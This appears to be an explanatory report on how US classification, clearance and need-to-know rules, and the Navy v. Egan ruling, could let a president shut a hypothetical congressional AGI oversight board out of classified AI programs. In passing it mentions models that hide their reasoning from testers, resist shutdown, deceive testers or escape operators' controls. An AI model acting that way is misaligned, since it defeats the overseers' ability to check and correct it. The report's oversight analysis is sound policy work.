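# Security clearance control and the exclusion of overseers from classified AI programs

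## How does the US government decide who may see classified information?

In the United States, the executive branch decides which government information is classified and who may read it. Its authority to do so comes mostly from executive orders, which are written presidential directives to departments and agencies, and less from statutes. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, traces the classification rules largely to a series of executive orders that presidents had issued over the previous fifty years.

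That arrangement could matter a great deal to a body that Congress created to oversee a secret program. Suppose Congress passed a law creating an AGI oversight board to review, and perhaps approve, the key decisions of a government-run or government-controlled project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Suppose the law also let a president dismiss board members only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct (for-cause removal protection). A president who wanted the board out of the way might not need to dismiss anyone, because a member can lose access to classified information while staying in office. Could a president shut out a whole board this way? No such board is known to exist, so the example is hypothetical, but the orders, statutes and court decisions that would apply to it are real.

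Three separate decisions determine whether a person may see a classified document. An official decides how secret the document is, a security office decides whether the person is eligible to see secrets of that level, and somebody inside the executive branch decides whether the person needs this document for their work. Suppose one member of the board, a computer scientist who came from a university and has never held a government job, wants to read the project's safety test results.

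### Classification

Classified information is information that the executive branch has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The current rules for marking it come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under section 1.1, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, which is the power to make the initial decision that information is secret. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must also fall within one of eight subject categories, one of which covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. How much AI work falls within the scientific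 and technological category is a large question, but this section assumes that the computer scientist's test results fall within it.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if that damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to classify the information must leave it unclassified. A board member who thought an official had ignored that last rule could not rely on it in court, because section 1.1(b) creates no right to judicial review.

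The president and vice president hold original classification authority. Agency heads and other officials whom the president designates also hold it, and they can delegate it in writing to subordinates. Someone who only copies or summarizes classified material doesn't need this authority but must carry over the markings, so an engineer who summarized secret test results for the board would produce another classified document.

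An official with the right authority can block the computer scientist's access to the results without changing her clearance. If she holds a Secret clearance and the official classifies the results as Top Secret, she cannot read them until a security office approves her for the higher level.

The order's main guard against abuse is section 1.7(a), which bars anyone from classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, restrain competition, or hold back information that does not need protection on national security grounds. The list does not explicitly mention keeping information from an oversight body. Suppose the safety tests showed that the project had broken the law. An official would violate the order by classifying the results to hide this from the board, but not by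 classifying them because a rival state could learn from them, even if he was also glad that the board's work would be harder. Because the rule depends on the official's purpose, one who has a real security reason will seldom have to admit to any other.

Enforcement of the list also stays inside the executive branch. Under section 1.8, an authorized holder of information can challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, and can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from six departments and offices. Only someone who already meets the conditions for access is an authorized holder, so once the computer scientist loses access, she also loses this way of objecting. She could still request a declassification review, as members of the public do. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which sits in the National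 Archives and supervises the classification system, staffs the appeals panel. ISOO's director reported in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 appeals were pending, more than half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. The panel's rulings on declassification bind the whole government, and agencies can appeal them only to the president.

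### Clearance

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to receive classified information up to a given level. It does not by itself give access to any document, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Clearances come under a second order, *Executive Order 12968*, which President Clinton signed in August 1995. The order covers "employees", a term that includes contractors, consultants and other people who act for an agency, so the members of a board inside the executive branch would almost certainly fall under it. Under section 3.1(a), nobody becomes eligible because of a title, rank or position, so even a member confirmed by the Senate would need a clearance.

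Under both orders, an agency should establish that a person needs access before it opens a clearance case. If an agency saw no need, it could leave the computer scientist's case unopened, and she would have no finding against her to appeal.

If the agency goes ahead, investigators look into her background. She must give written consent for them to obtain her financial records, credit reports and records of foreign travel for as long as she has access and for three years afterwards. They can use that consent if, for instance, she has money that nobody can explain. Trained adjudicators then weigh what the investigators found. Access must be "clearly consistent with the national security interests of the United States", and any doubt counts against the applicant.

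Adjudicators apply a common set of thirteen guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence signed them in December 2016 to replace guidelines from 2005, according to *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017) on the news and jobs site ClearanceJobs. *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, a guide by the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group, lists allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, personal conduct, finances and alcohol among them. Under foreign influence, an adjudicator could consider an academic's relatives or close collaborators abroad even if the academic had done nothing wrong. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a directive on clearances for contractors' staff, now includes the same guidelines, so they would also apply to engineers at an AI company working for the department.

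Because this process takes time, an agency can grant temporary eligibility during the first investigation. A president can do the same on a larger scale. In January 2025 President Trump issued a memo giving incoming appointees interim clearances of up to six months, during which the FBI was to carry out its usual investigations. According to ClearanceJobs' *Trump Signs Two Security Clearance Related Executive Orders* (2025), the memo cited delays in the process, while critics saw it more as an exercise of the president's authority to grant clearances at his discretion. A friendly president could let a board's members read documents in their first week, but a board that depended on such favors would have little to rely on under the next president.

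Losing a clearance follows a set procedure, at least on paper. Officials may reinvestigate the computer scientist at any time if they have reason to believe that she no longer meets the standards. If they then find against her, section 5.2(a) of Order 12968 lays out what the agency owes her:

- a written explanation, as detailed as national security and other law permit;
- on request, and within 30 days, the documents behind the decision, to the extent that the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act would give them to her;
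- the chance to hire a lawyer at her own expense, reply in writing and ask for a review;
- a personal appearance before someone other than the investigators;
- a written appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

The agency head appoints that panel and may also take the final decision personally, on the panel's recommendation.

The same agency head can limit or bypass this procedure. Under section 5.2(d), the head or the principal deputy can certify that a step, such as handing over documents, would damage national security by revealing classified information, and the agency then skips that step. Section 5.2(e) preserves any power the head has under other laws or orders to deny or terminate access. The head may use that power after determining that the normal procedure "cannot be invoked in a manner that is consistent with national security".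 Each of these determinations is "conclusive", so the computer scientist cannot appeal it within the agency. She also cannot sue under the order, because section 7.2(e) provides that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

None of this directly affects her job, because section 2.1(a) separates findings about eligibility from decisions about hiring or keeping a person. That separation may offer little protection to an ordinary employee whose post requires a clearance, since the post is hard to keep without one. But it lets the government deny classified information to a board member whom the president cannot easily dismiss, without removing that member from the board.

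### Need-to-know and special access programs

Even if the computer scientist has a Top Secret clearance that nobody intends to revoke, Section 4.1(a) of the Obama administration's order also requires her to sign an approved nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. She controls only whether she signs, because Section 6.1(dd) defines need-to-know as "a determination within the executive branch" that a person requires specific classified information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function".

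A member of a board that Congress had created to review the project would have a strong argument that reading its safety tests is such a function. But even if she needs to read them, executive officials must first determine that she does, and the officials best placed to decide this may be the ones whose work she wants to review.

In practice, whoever holds a document often decides who may see it. Section 2.5(b) of Order 12968 requires employees who hold classified information to check that a recipient has both a clearance and a need-to-know before sharing it, and to challenge requests that do not appear well-founded. A project manager, or any of the manager's superiors up to the president, could turn the computer scientist down on these grounds.

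The procedure for explanation and appeal applies when officials find that a person fails the order's standards of loyalty and trustworthiness. It does not cover the denial of a need-to-know, which involves no such finding. Officials can also decide that a board member no longer needs any access to classified information. They must then end her access under section 2.1(b)(4), and section 5.1 makes their decision discretionary and conclusive. The effect is close to that of a revocation, but without the written reasons or the appeal panel, and the government does not have to claim that a respected scientist is a security risk. This looks like the easier method for an administration that wants to exclude a board quietly.

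Some provisions favor wider access. Agency heads must have procedures that make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions for access. Since need-to-know is one of those conditions, the rule helps the computer scientist only after someone has decided that she needs the information. She might be able to get the test results from another agency that already has them. Under section 4.1(i), agencies may generally share classified information with each other without asking the agency it came from, provided the recipient meets the access conditions. The originating agency can prevent this by marking the document to require its prior authorization.

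The tightest form of control is the special access program, which limits information to people approved for that program, in addition to the ordinary rules for its classification level. Being "read in" means being formally admitted to one. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials and their principal deputies can create such a program: the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, and the heads of the defense, state, homeland security and energy departments. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal eligibility criteria would not protect it well enough. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Officials could probably justify this finding without much difficulty for an AGI project that foreign intelligence services badly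 wanted to copy.

The head of the agency that created a special access program or, for intelligence programs, the intelligence director sets the procedures for admitting people. A Top Secret clearance is not enough. Under Order 12968, agencies should not deny someone already in one special access program eligibility for another of the same sensitivity unless they have substantial information against that person. The person must still have a need for access, and the member cannot appeal the decision on whether she has one.

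ISOO is the best guide in either order to how an AGI oversight board might fare, because ISOO is itself an overseer. Under section 4.3(b)(3), its director must have access to special access programs to do the office's work, but an agency head may limit that access to the director and one other employee or, for programs that are "extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable", to the director alone. If the same rule applied to a board of five with a technical staff, an agency head could limit access to the chair alone. The chair would then have to judge the test results without help and might be unable to discuss them with the other four members before a vote.

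An agency can also refuse access completely. Section 5.2(b)(4) lets ISOO review agencies' classification programs on site and require reports and information from them. If an agency head or senior agency official believes that access to a category of information would pose an exceptional national security risk, that official has 60 days to send the president a written justification for refusing. ISOO goes without access until the president responds, and the order sets no deadline for a response, so a president could block access indefinitely without formally refusing it.

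### Access without a clearance

Some officials can see classified information without a clearance. According to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023), the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges have access through their constitutional offices. Order 12968 expressly excludes the president and vice president from its definition of "employee". These offices do not entitle their holders to see everything. What members of Congress see depends largely on their committee assignments, which party leaders control, so a senator with no seat on a relevant committee may know less about a secret program than a junior engineer who works on it.

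Board members would hold offices created by statute, and they could not claim this treatment just because their posts were important. Placing the board outside the executive branch would not clearly solve the problem either. Order 12968 covers people who work for executive agencies or act on their behalf, but the access conditions in section 4.1(a) of Order 13526 apply to any "person", and executive branch officials would still decide who meets them.

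### Who can refuse, and who can change the rules

Any one of several officials can keep the computer scientist from seeing the results. An official with classification authority can classify them above her clearance level. An agency head can terminate her eligibility, and the manager of a special access program's records can withhold them because she is not on the access list. Approval at the other steps does not make up for any of these refusals. Even a member with the highest clearance and an undisputed need for last year's test results may have no access to this year's if the project has moved them into a special access program.

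The president can direct or overrule any of these officials, and can also act personally. In 2025 President Trump issued an order revoking the clearances of former president Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and attorneys involved in legal actions against him, ClearanceJobs reported. An earlier order rescinded the clearance eligibility of a law firm's employees, but he later backed down from it.

Presidents can also rewrite the orders without a vote in Congress. A single sentence in President Obama's classification order revoked President Clinton's 1995 order and President George W. Bush's 2003 amendments to it. A later president could narrow the definition of need-to-know in the same way, or take away ISOO's access to special access programs.

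The two basic orders have survived so far. In August 2026 ISOO's director issued new procedures for the appeals panel and described Order 13526 as the source of the rules for national security classification. Order 12968 also appears to be in force, with no sign that anyone amended or replaced it in 2025 or 2026. Earlier presidents did change its 1995 wording, and a Department of Energy rule on the department's own clearance procedures cites it "as amended". The 1995 text leaves the common guidelines to the Security Policy Board, but the Director of National Intelligence now issues them. President Trump's interim clearances and revocations of 2025 show how much a president can do while leaving both orders in force.

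Statutes are harder for a president to get around. Section 6.2(a) of Order 13526 leaves in place the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act and the National Security Act, including those for Restricted Data, which is nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act itself makes secret. Since 1994, Congress has also required a procedure for access. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3161. Procedures* (2014), the president "shall" establish rules on access to classified information that bind every department and agency. Under the same provision's older number, the U.S. Code's *50 USC 435*, executive branch employees who face denial or termination of access must at least be told the reasons and given an adequate opportunity to respond before the agency's final action.

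A president who repealed Order 12968 would therefore have to replace it with another procedure. The replacement could offer fewer protections, and it could keep the exceptions for agency heads, because the statute preserves their power to deny or terminate access under other laws and executive orders. If the computer scientist went to court, a judge might hear a claim that officials had skipped the required steps or violated the Constitution. But since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), according to ClearanceJobs' summary of the law, courts may not review officials' judgment of whether she was a security risk unless Congress explicitly directs them to.

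## How much frontier AI work could a president classify?

Control over clearances gives a president power over a board only where the board needs classified information. If the safety tests were unclassified, losing her clearance would matter little to the computer scientist. The president's power is therefore limited by how much frontier AI work, meaning work on the most capable models of the day, officials could lawfully classify. That depends mostly on who does the work and for whom.

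The Obama administration's order sets four conditions for classification. The one most likely to protect a private company's work requires that the government own the information, control it or have had it produced. "Control" is the hardest of these terms to interpret because the order never defines it. Under section 6.2(c), an agency head who is unsure whether the word covers a company's model can ask the Attorney General for an interpretation. The president appoints the Attorney General, so a broad interpretation might not be hard to get.

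The subject categories in section 1.4 would seldom prevent a president from classifying frontier AI work. Besides scientific and technological matters, they include "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects, plans, or protection services" relating to national security, and a test of what a dangerous model can do fits that description closely. Other categories cover cryptology, weapons systems and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The documents an oversight board would most want to read are therefore among the easiest to place in a category.

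Section 1.7(b), however, bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". The White House's 1982 order on national security information contained almost the same sentence. This exemption would probably cover a mathematical result about why larger neural networks learn more reliably, but not a method for making a model write better cyberattacks. A lot of safety research falls between the two. A university would see a technique for detecting when a model deceives its testers as basic science, while an intelligence agency that runs such models might see it as part of its own defenses. The word "clearly" should favor the university, but the official who classifies the work makes the first judgment.

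### A private lab's unreleased model

Suppose a company uses its own money to train a model that can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. The company has not released the model, and its engineers have written a report on what it can do. The report fits at least two of the categories, and disclosing it could do serious damage. But the government doesn't own the report, didn't produce or commission it, and on an ordinary reading doesn't control it, so officials could not classify it. The order would not prevent the company from giving the report to an oversight board or posting it online.

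A government lawyer might reply that the power to stop a company from releasing a model amounts to control, but this argument seems weak. Many industries need the government's permission to sell or export something, and if permission meant control, officials could classify much of what those industries know. The administration used a power of this kind in 2026, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The shutdown lasted nineteen days and rested on an export control order, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion piece by an AI policy consultant. The episode shows that a president can keep a model off the market without making anything about it secret.

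A company with closer ties to the government has less freedom. Section 1.3(e) covers federal contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. If one of them produces something that appears to need classification, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If a federal research grant had paid for the work on the power-grid model, this rule could apply to the engineers' report.

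Nothing in the order prevents a president from striking the ownership condition, but the change might not achieve much. De Mooy points out that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties unless a statute already grants the power. Engineers who have never worked for the government and never signed a nondisclosure agreement would have a good argument that the new wording did not bind them. Congress passed a statute for nuclear weapons information, and a president who wanted to make private AI research secret would probably need one too.

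The government can still classify what it knows about the company. If an intelligence agency learned that foreign spies had copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the agency's report would be government information. A board could then know everything the company knows and still be unaware of the theft.

### The same model, tested or adapted for the government

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers for testing private models before release. Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none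 of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Google and Microsoft had agreed a month earlier to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

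Section 3(a) of the White House's order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure what models can do in cyber operations and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly develop the process. The NSA's director then decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

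Suppose the company with the power-grid model takes part, and the NSA's testers use the model to find forty unknown flaws. Officials can classify the testers' report because the government produced it. The company's own report may list the same flaws but still belongs to the company, so the same findings could appear in both a secret document and one that isn't secret. The order requires the government to accept confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms when it gets access to a model, which suggests that it is borrowing the model rather than taking control of it.

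That separation may not last, because the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If a cleared engineer copied classified findings into the company's safety report, those findings would stay classified. Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's order, officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the usual standards for classification. For example, an NSA analyst might produce a classified document by compiling published test scores to work out which models could attack which kinds of equipment.

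A contract could allow officials to classify more of the company's work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the executive order, directs national security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. If a commercial product is inadequate, agencies may use customized systems or develop their own. If the company retrained its model for a defense agency, the new weights and the tests of the retrained model would be produced for the government, and officials could classify them if the other conditions held. The original model would stay private.

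The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause looks much more like control than a 30-day test does. The classification order gives this reading some support, because its definition of "records" in section 6.1(hh) includes a contractor's records that are subject to an agency's control under the terms of the contract. That definition covers only records and does not settle what "control" means in section 1.1, but it suggests that control depends on the terms of the contract.

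The contract could also restrict what the company says about its commercial product. If its engineers discovered that the retrained model hides its reasoning from testers, the cause might well lie in the original model, which by then could have millions of users. The engineers might have to withhold the discovery while the agency decided whether to classify it, because they made it on a government contract. If the agency classified it, the company would know about a defect in its own product but could not describe how it found it. A board without classified access could still ask for tests of the commercial version, but it would not learn what the company had found in the military one.

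### A nationalized project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines what would happen if the US government brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. The idea has some official support, since the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in its 2024 report.

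A president might be able to start such a project without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept national defense contracts. She suggests that, read literally, the Act would let the government take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If it worked, the company with the power-grid model would have to produce information for the government.

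Inside a nationalized project, the ownership condition would exclude almost nothing from classification, because the government would own or have commissioned nearly every document. The order's other limits would still apply, including its protection for basic research not clearly related to national security. But if the project existed for reasons of national security, its managers could argue that all of its research was clearly related. A project scientist might then need permission to show a colleague a result on detecting deception in models that a university scientist without government ties could publish.

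Officials could classify whole subjects in advance instead of deciding about each document separately. Section 2.2 of the classification order tells agencies to prepare classification guides, which list what staff must treat as classified and at what level. An official responsible for the program can approve the guide if that official also has the necessary classification authority. A single entry covering, for example, tests of whether a model resists being shut down could make every later report on the subject Top Secret. Such information stays classified for 10 years by default, and officials can set a period of up to 25 years.

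Much of this secrecy would be reasonable. A hostile state that stole the weights would have the project's main product, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the think tank RAND that companies may be unable to prevent such a theft without government help. Having a legitimate reason for secrecy makes abuse harder to detect, because a manager who wanted to hide bad test results from the board could cite the same risk of espionage as a manager who was honestly worried about it.

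### The unpublished framework

Officials can withhold a great deal without classifying it, and the framework for testing private models is a recent example. The White House said in August 2026 that it had finished the framework by its deadline. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The public still could not read it, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release it. The executive order did not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

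Even the companies that took part had limited access. The White House had shared a draft with them and received their corrections, but when it presented the final text in early August, it did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an article from September. The final text contained no process for telling the public about incidents. In August, people briefed on the White House meetings had told Axios for an earlier *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework left out open models. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know the names of the trusted partners or the exact thresholds.

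Officials have a fair argument for hiding the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. They have a weaker argument for hiding the categories of capability that trigger a review. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls, which for decades have relied on published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to do the same for AI by keeping the tests secret but publishing the criteria for review, so that developers can predict whether their models will face one.

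Because the framework is unclassified, outsiders can seek it under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued under that law on September 1, 2026. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names the Treasury among the defendants, and its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* argues that the public deserves to know how the government will decide which models it approves. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the text. Five days later, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wrote that the government had given Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, and he described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

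The suit would be much harder to win if the framework were classified, because the act exempts properly classified records. Section 1.7(d) of the Obama administration's order lets officials classify a document even after someone has requested it, as long as the government has never officially disclosed the information and the document meets the usual standards. The agency head, the deputy or the senior official in charge of classification must take part in or direct the decision. Each document requires its own decision, so hiding a whole archive this way would be difficult, but hiding one framework would be feasible.

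### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Before the new executive order, the government's most visible tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that published some of its assessments. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work should be public.

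The instruction is not public, but members of both parties took the reports seriously. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about them on June 30. His office released the letter with a statement in favor of letting CAISI publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the Commerce Secretary in August why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also dates the halt to June and adds that the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May.

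The halt was probably not complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, two weeks after the order. By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was publishing again in at least one form. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. This guidance is general and does not describe how any particular American model performed.

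If the reports are right, officials silenced an evaluator without classifying its work. Section 1.7(a) bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but it does not cover an order to stop publishing unclassified reports. The administration could also influence CAISI more directly, by dismissing its leader. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed the center's new leader, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. A president who can dismiss an overseer that quickly, without having to show cause, has little need to revoke a clearance.

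### Proposals for an AGI oversight board

The hypothetical board in this report resembles one that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends as one of seven safety features for a centralized project. Its members would be technical experts qualified to assess AI risk, and Congress would give them binding legal authority to approve or reject key decisions. The most important decisions, in her view, are whether to train a new model and whether to give an existing system wider permissions. The board would also approve limits on how far AI systems could take over the project's own research.

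A board with those powers would need a steady supply of secret information, and much of the proposal deals with how to provide it. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they had increased the effective computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a predetermined list. They would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to justify halting the project. The reports would go to an internal audit team, a risk monitoring team and the project's leadership, made up of the board and selected executive officials. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could object through a representative who kept their names secret.

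Hastings-Woodhouse's model for emergencies is CRITIC, a system the government created in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it to its final recipients. If an AGI project copied that arrangement, the board would receive its most urgent warnings through an agency that answers to the president.

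All of these channels work only if the board's members may lawfully read what comes through them. Many experts of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind work at universities and companies and would not hold a clearance when chosen. She does not say in her executive summary how the government would vet them or what would happen if it later withdrew their access. Congress could give the board binding authority without settling either question. A statute could let the board veto a training run but leave executive officials to decide whether its members could see the run's safety tests.

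Of the main government initiatives of 2026, neither the executive order on frontier models nor the national security memorandum creates an independent board, and President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is a task force within the administration. The force began work in October and told AI labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

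No enacted law is known to create an AGI oversight board, and the most prominent bills on frontier AI take other approaches. The Congressional Research Service names the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which deals with transparency and security testing. De Mooy adds the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees of serious incidents. As described, none of the three would create a board with power over a government project, but a proposal for one could be in a less prominent bill or in a section of a large defense bill.

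SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI accord with the administration, and in December 2026 the White House announced dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by January 31, 2027. These committees would answer to the companies, and if the government took over a company's most advanced work, committee members would need the executive branch's permission to read about it.

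## What did Navy v. Egan decide, and how far does it reach?

If officials revoked the computer scientist's clearance, she might ask a judge to examine their reasons. Her main obstacle would be Navy v. Egan, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a laborer at a submarine base. The ruling itself concerned one personnel statute, but lower courts have since expanded it into a general rule that judges do not second-guess clearance decisions. In Washington, D.C., that rule now blocks even claims that officials violated the Constitution when they revoked a clearance.

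### Thomas Egan and the Navy

Justice Blackmun's opinion in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerns Thomas Egan, who started a civilian job at the Trident Naval Refit Facility in Bremerton, Washington, in November 1981. Workers there repaired and resupplied submarines that carried nuclear weapons. Every job at the facility counted as sensitive, so Egan could keep his only if he passed a security check. He became a laborer leader the following April, but he had limited duties and could not board a submarine during the check.

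In February 1983 the Navy told Egan it intended to deny him a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier firearm convictions he had left off his job application, and his own statements about past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he hadn't understood the form to ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had caused him no trouble for three years. He also sent favorable material from his supervisors. The Navy denied the clearance anyway. The facility had no nonsensitive job to offer him, so it dismissed him that July.

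Federal employees can challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a body within the executive branch. Under the civil service statute, an agency may dismiss an employee only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and the Board upholds the dismissal if most of the evidence supports it. Both sides agreed that Egan could appeal, but they disagreed about whether the Board could review the merits of the clearance decision, meaning whether Egan was in fact a security risk, or only whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure.

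A presiding official at the Board ruled that the Board could review the merits of the clearance denial. She said the Navy had to name its criteria, show that they were rationally connected to national security, and prove that Egan had done what it accused him of. The Navy had submitted no criteria, so she reversed the dismissal. In 1985 the full Board unanimously overruled her and held that it had no power to review the merits. The next year the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for the Board's cases, overruled the Board by a divided vote. The majority reasoned that because no provision ruled out review of clearance denials in cases like Egan's, there was a strong presumption that review was available.

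The Supreme Court sided with the Navy in February 1988 by five votes to three. Justice Kennedy took no part.

### The ruling on the statute

Blackmun described the question as the "narrow" one of whether a statute authorized the Board to review the substance of a clearance decision when it reviewed a dismissal. He concluded that no statute did. The Board could check whether Egan's job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one after following the required procedures, and whether a transfer to a nonsensitive job was feasible. It could not review whether the Navy had judged him correctly.

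One reason was that clearance denials are not among the "adverse actions" that the statute lets the Board review, which are removals, suspensions of more than 14 days, cuts in grade or pay, and short furloughs. Another was that doubts about a clearance count against the applicant. If the Navy had to support its denial by a preponderance of the evidence, applicants would win some doubtful cases, and Blackmun thought it "extremely unlikely" that Congress had wanted that.

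The list of adverse actions would be a particular problem for the computer scientist. Egan could appeal because the Navy had fired him, but if she lost her clearance and kept her office, grade and pay, the Board would have no adverse action to review.

Justice White dissented, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall. He pointed out that Congress had written a separate procedure for dismissals on national security grounds, which provided a hearing inside the agency but no outside review. White inferred that Congress wanted every dismissed employee to have a hearing on the reasons for the dismissal. The Navy had used the ordinary procedure instead, and the majority's ruling left Egan without that hearing. Blackmun answered that the security procedure was the harsher of the two, because it would have let the Navy suspend Egan without pay and denied him any outside review.

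### The passages on presidential power

These points limit only one board's power under one statute, but Blackmun also discussed the Constitution. He wrote that the president's authority to classify information and decide who can be trusted with it comes primarily from his role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". He also wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the agency responsible for protecting classified information must have broad discretion over who sees it. A president who wanted to exclude an oversight board could cite these passages without pointing to any statute that gave him the power.

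It is less clear that he could cite them against a statute. Blackmun wrote that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on executive authority in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". He thus accepted that Congress can change the usual result, though "specifically" suggests that a general employment law would not be enough. Blackmun did not say whether Congress may only authorize judges to review clearance decisions or may also restrict the decisions themselves. He also did not say what would happen if a president argued that such a statute invaded the president's constitutional powers, because Egan's case involved no such conflict.

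Louis Fisher, a specialist in constitutional law at the Law Library of Congress, thought the condition was the most neglected part of the opinion. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), he argues that the passages on presidential power strayed from the only question the justices had agreed to decide. Both sides had briefed the case as a dispute over what Congress intended. At oral argument, the government's lawyer accepted that the Board could review the Navy's procedures, though not the substance of its decision. According to Fisher, the line about power existing apart from a congressional grant came from the Justice Department's brief. He reads it to mean that a president may act when Congress has said nothing, not that he may defy a statute. Even the department left room for legislation, writing in the same brief that courts were reluctant to intrude "absent an unambiguous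 grant of jurisdiction by Congress".

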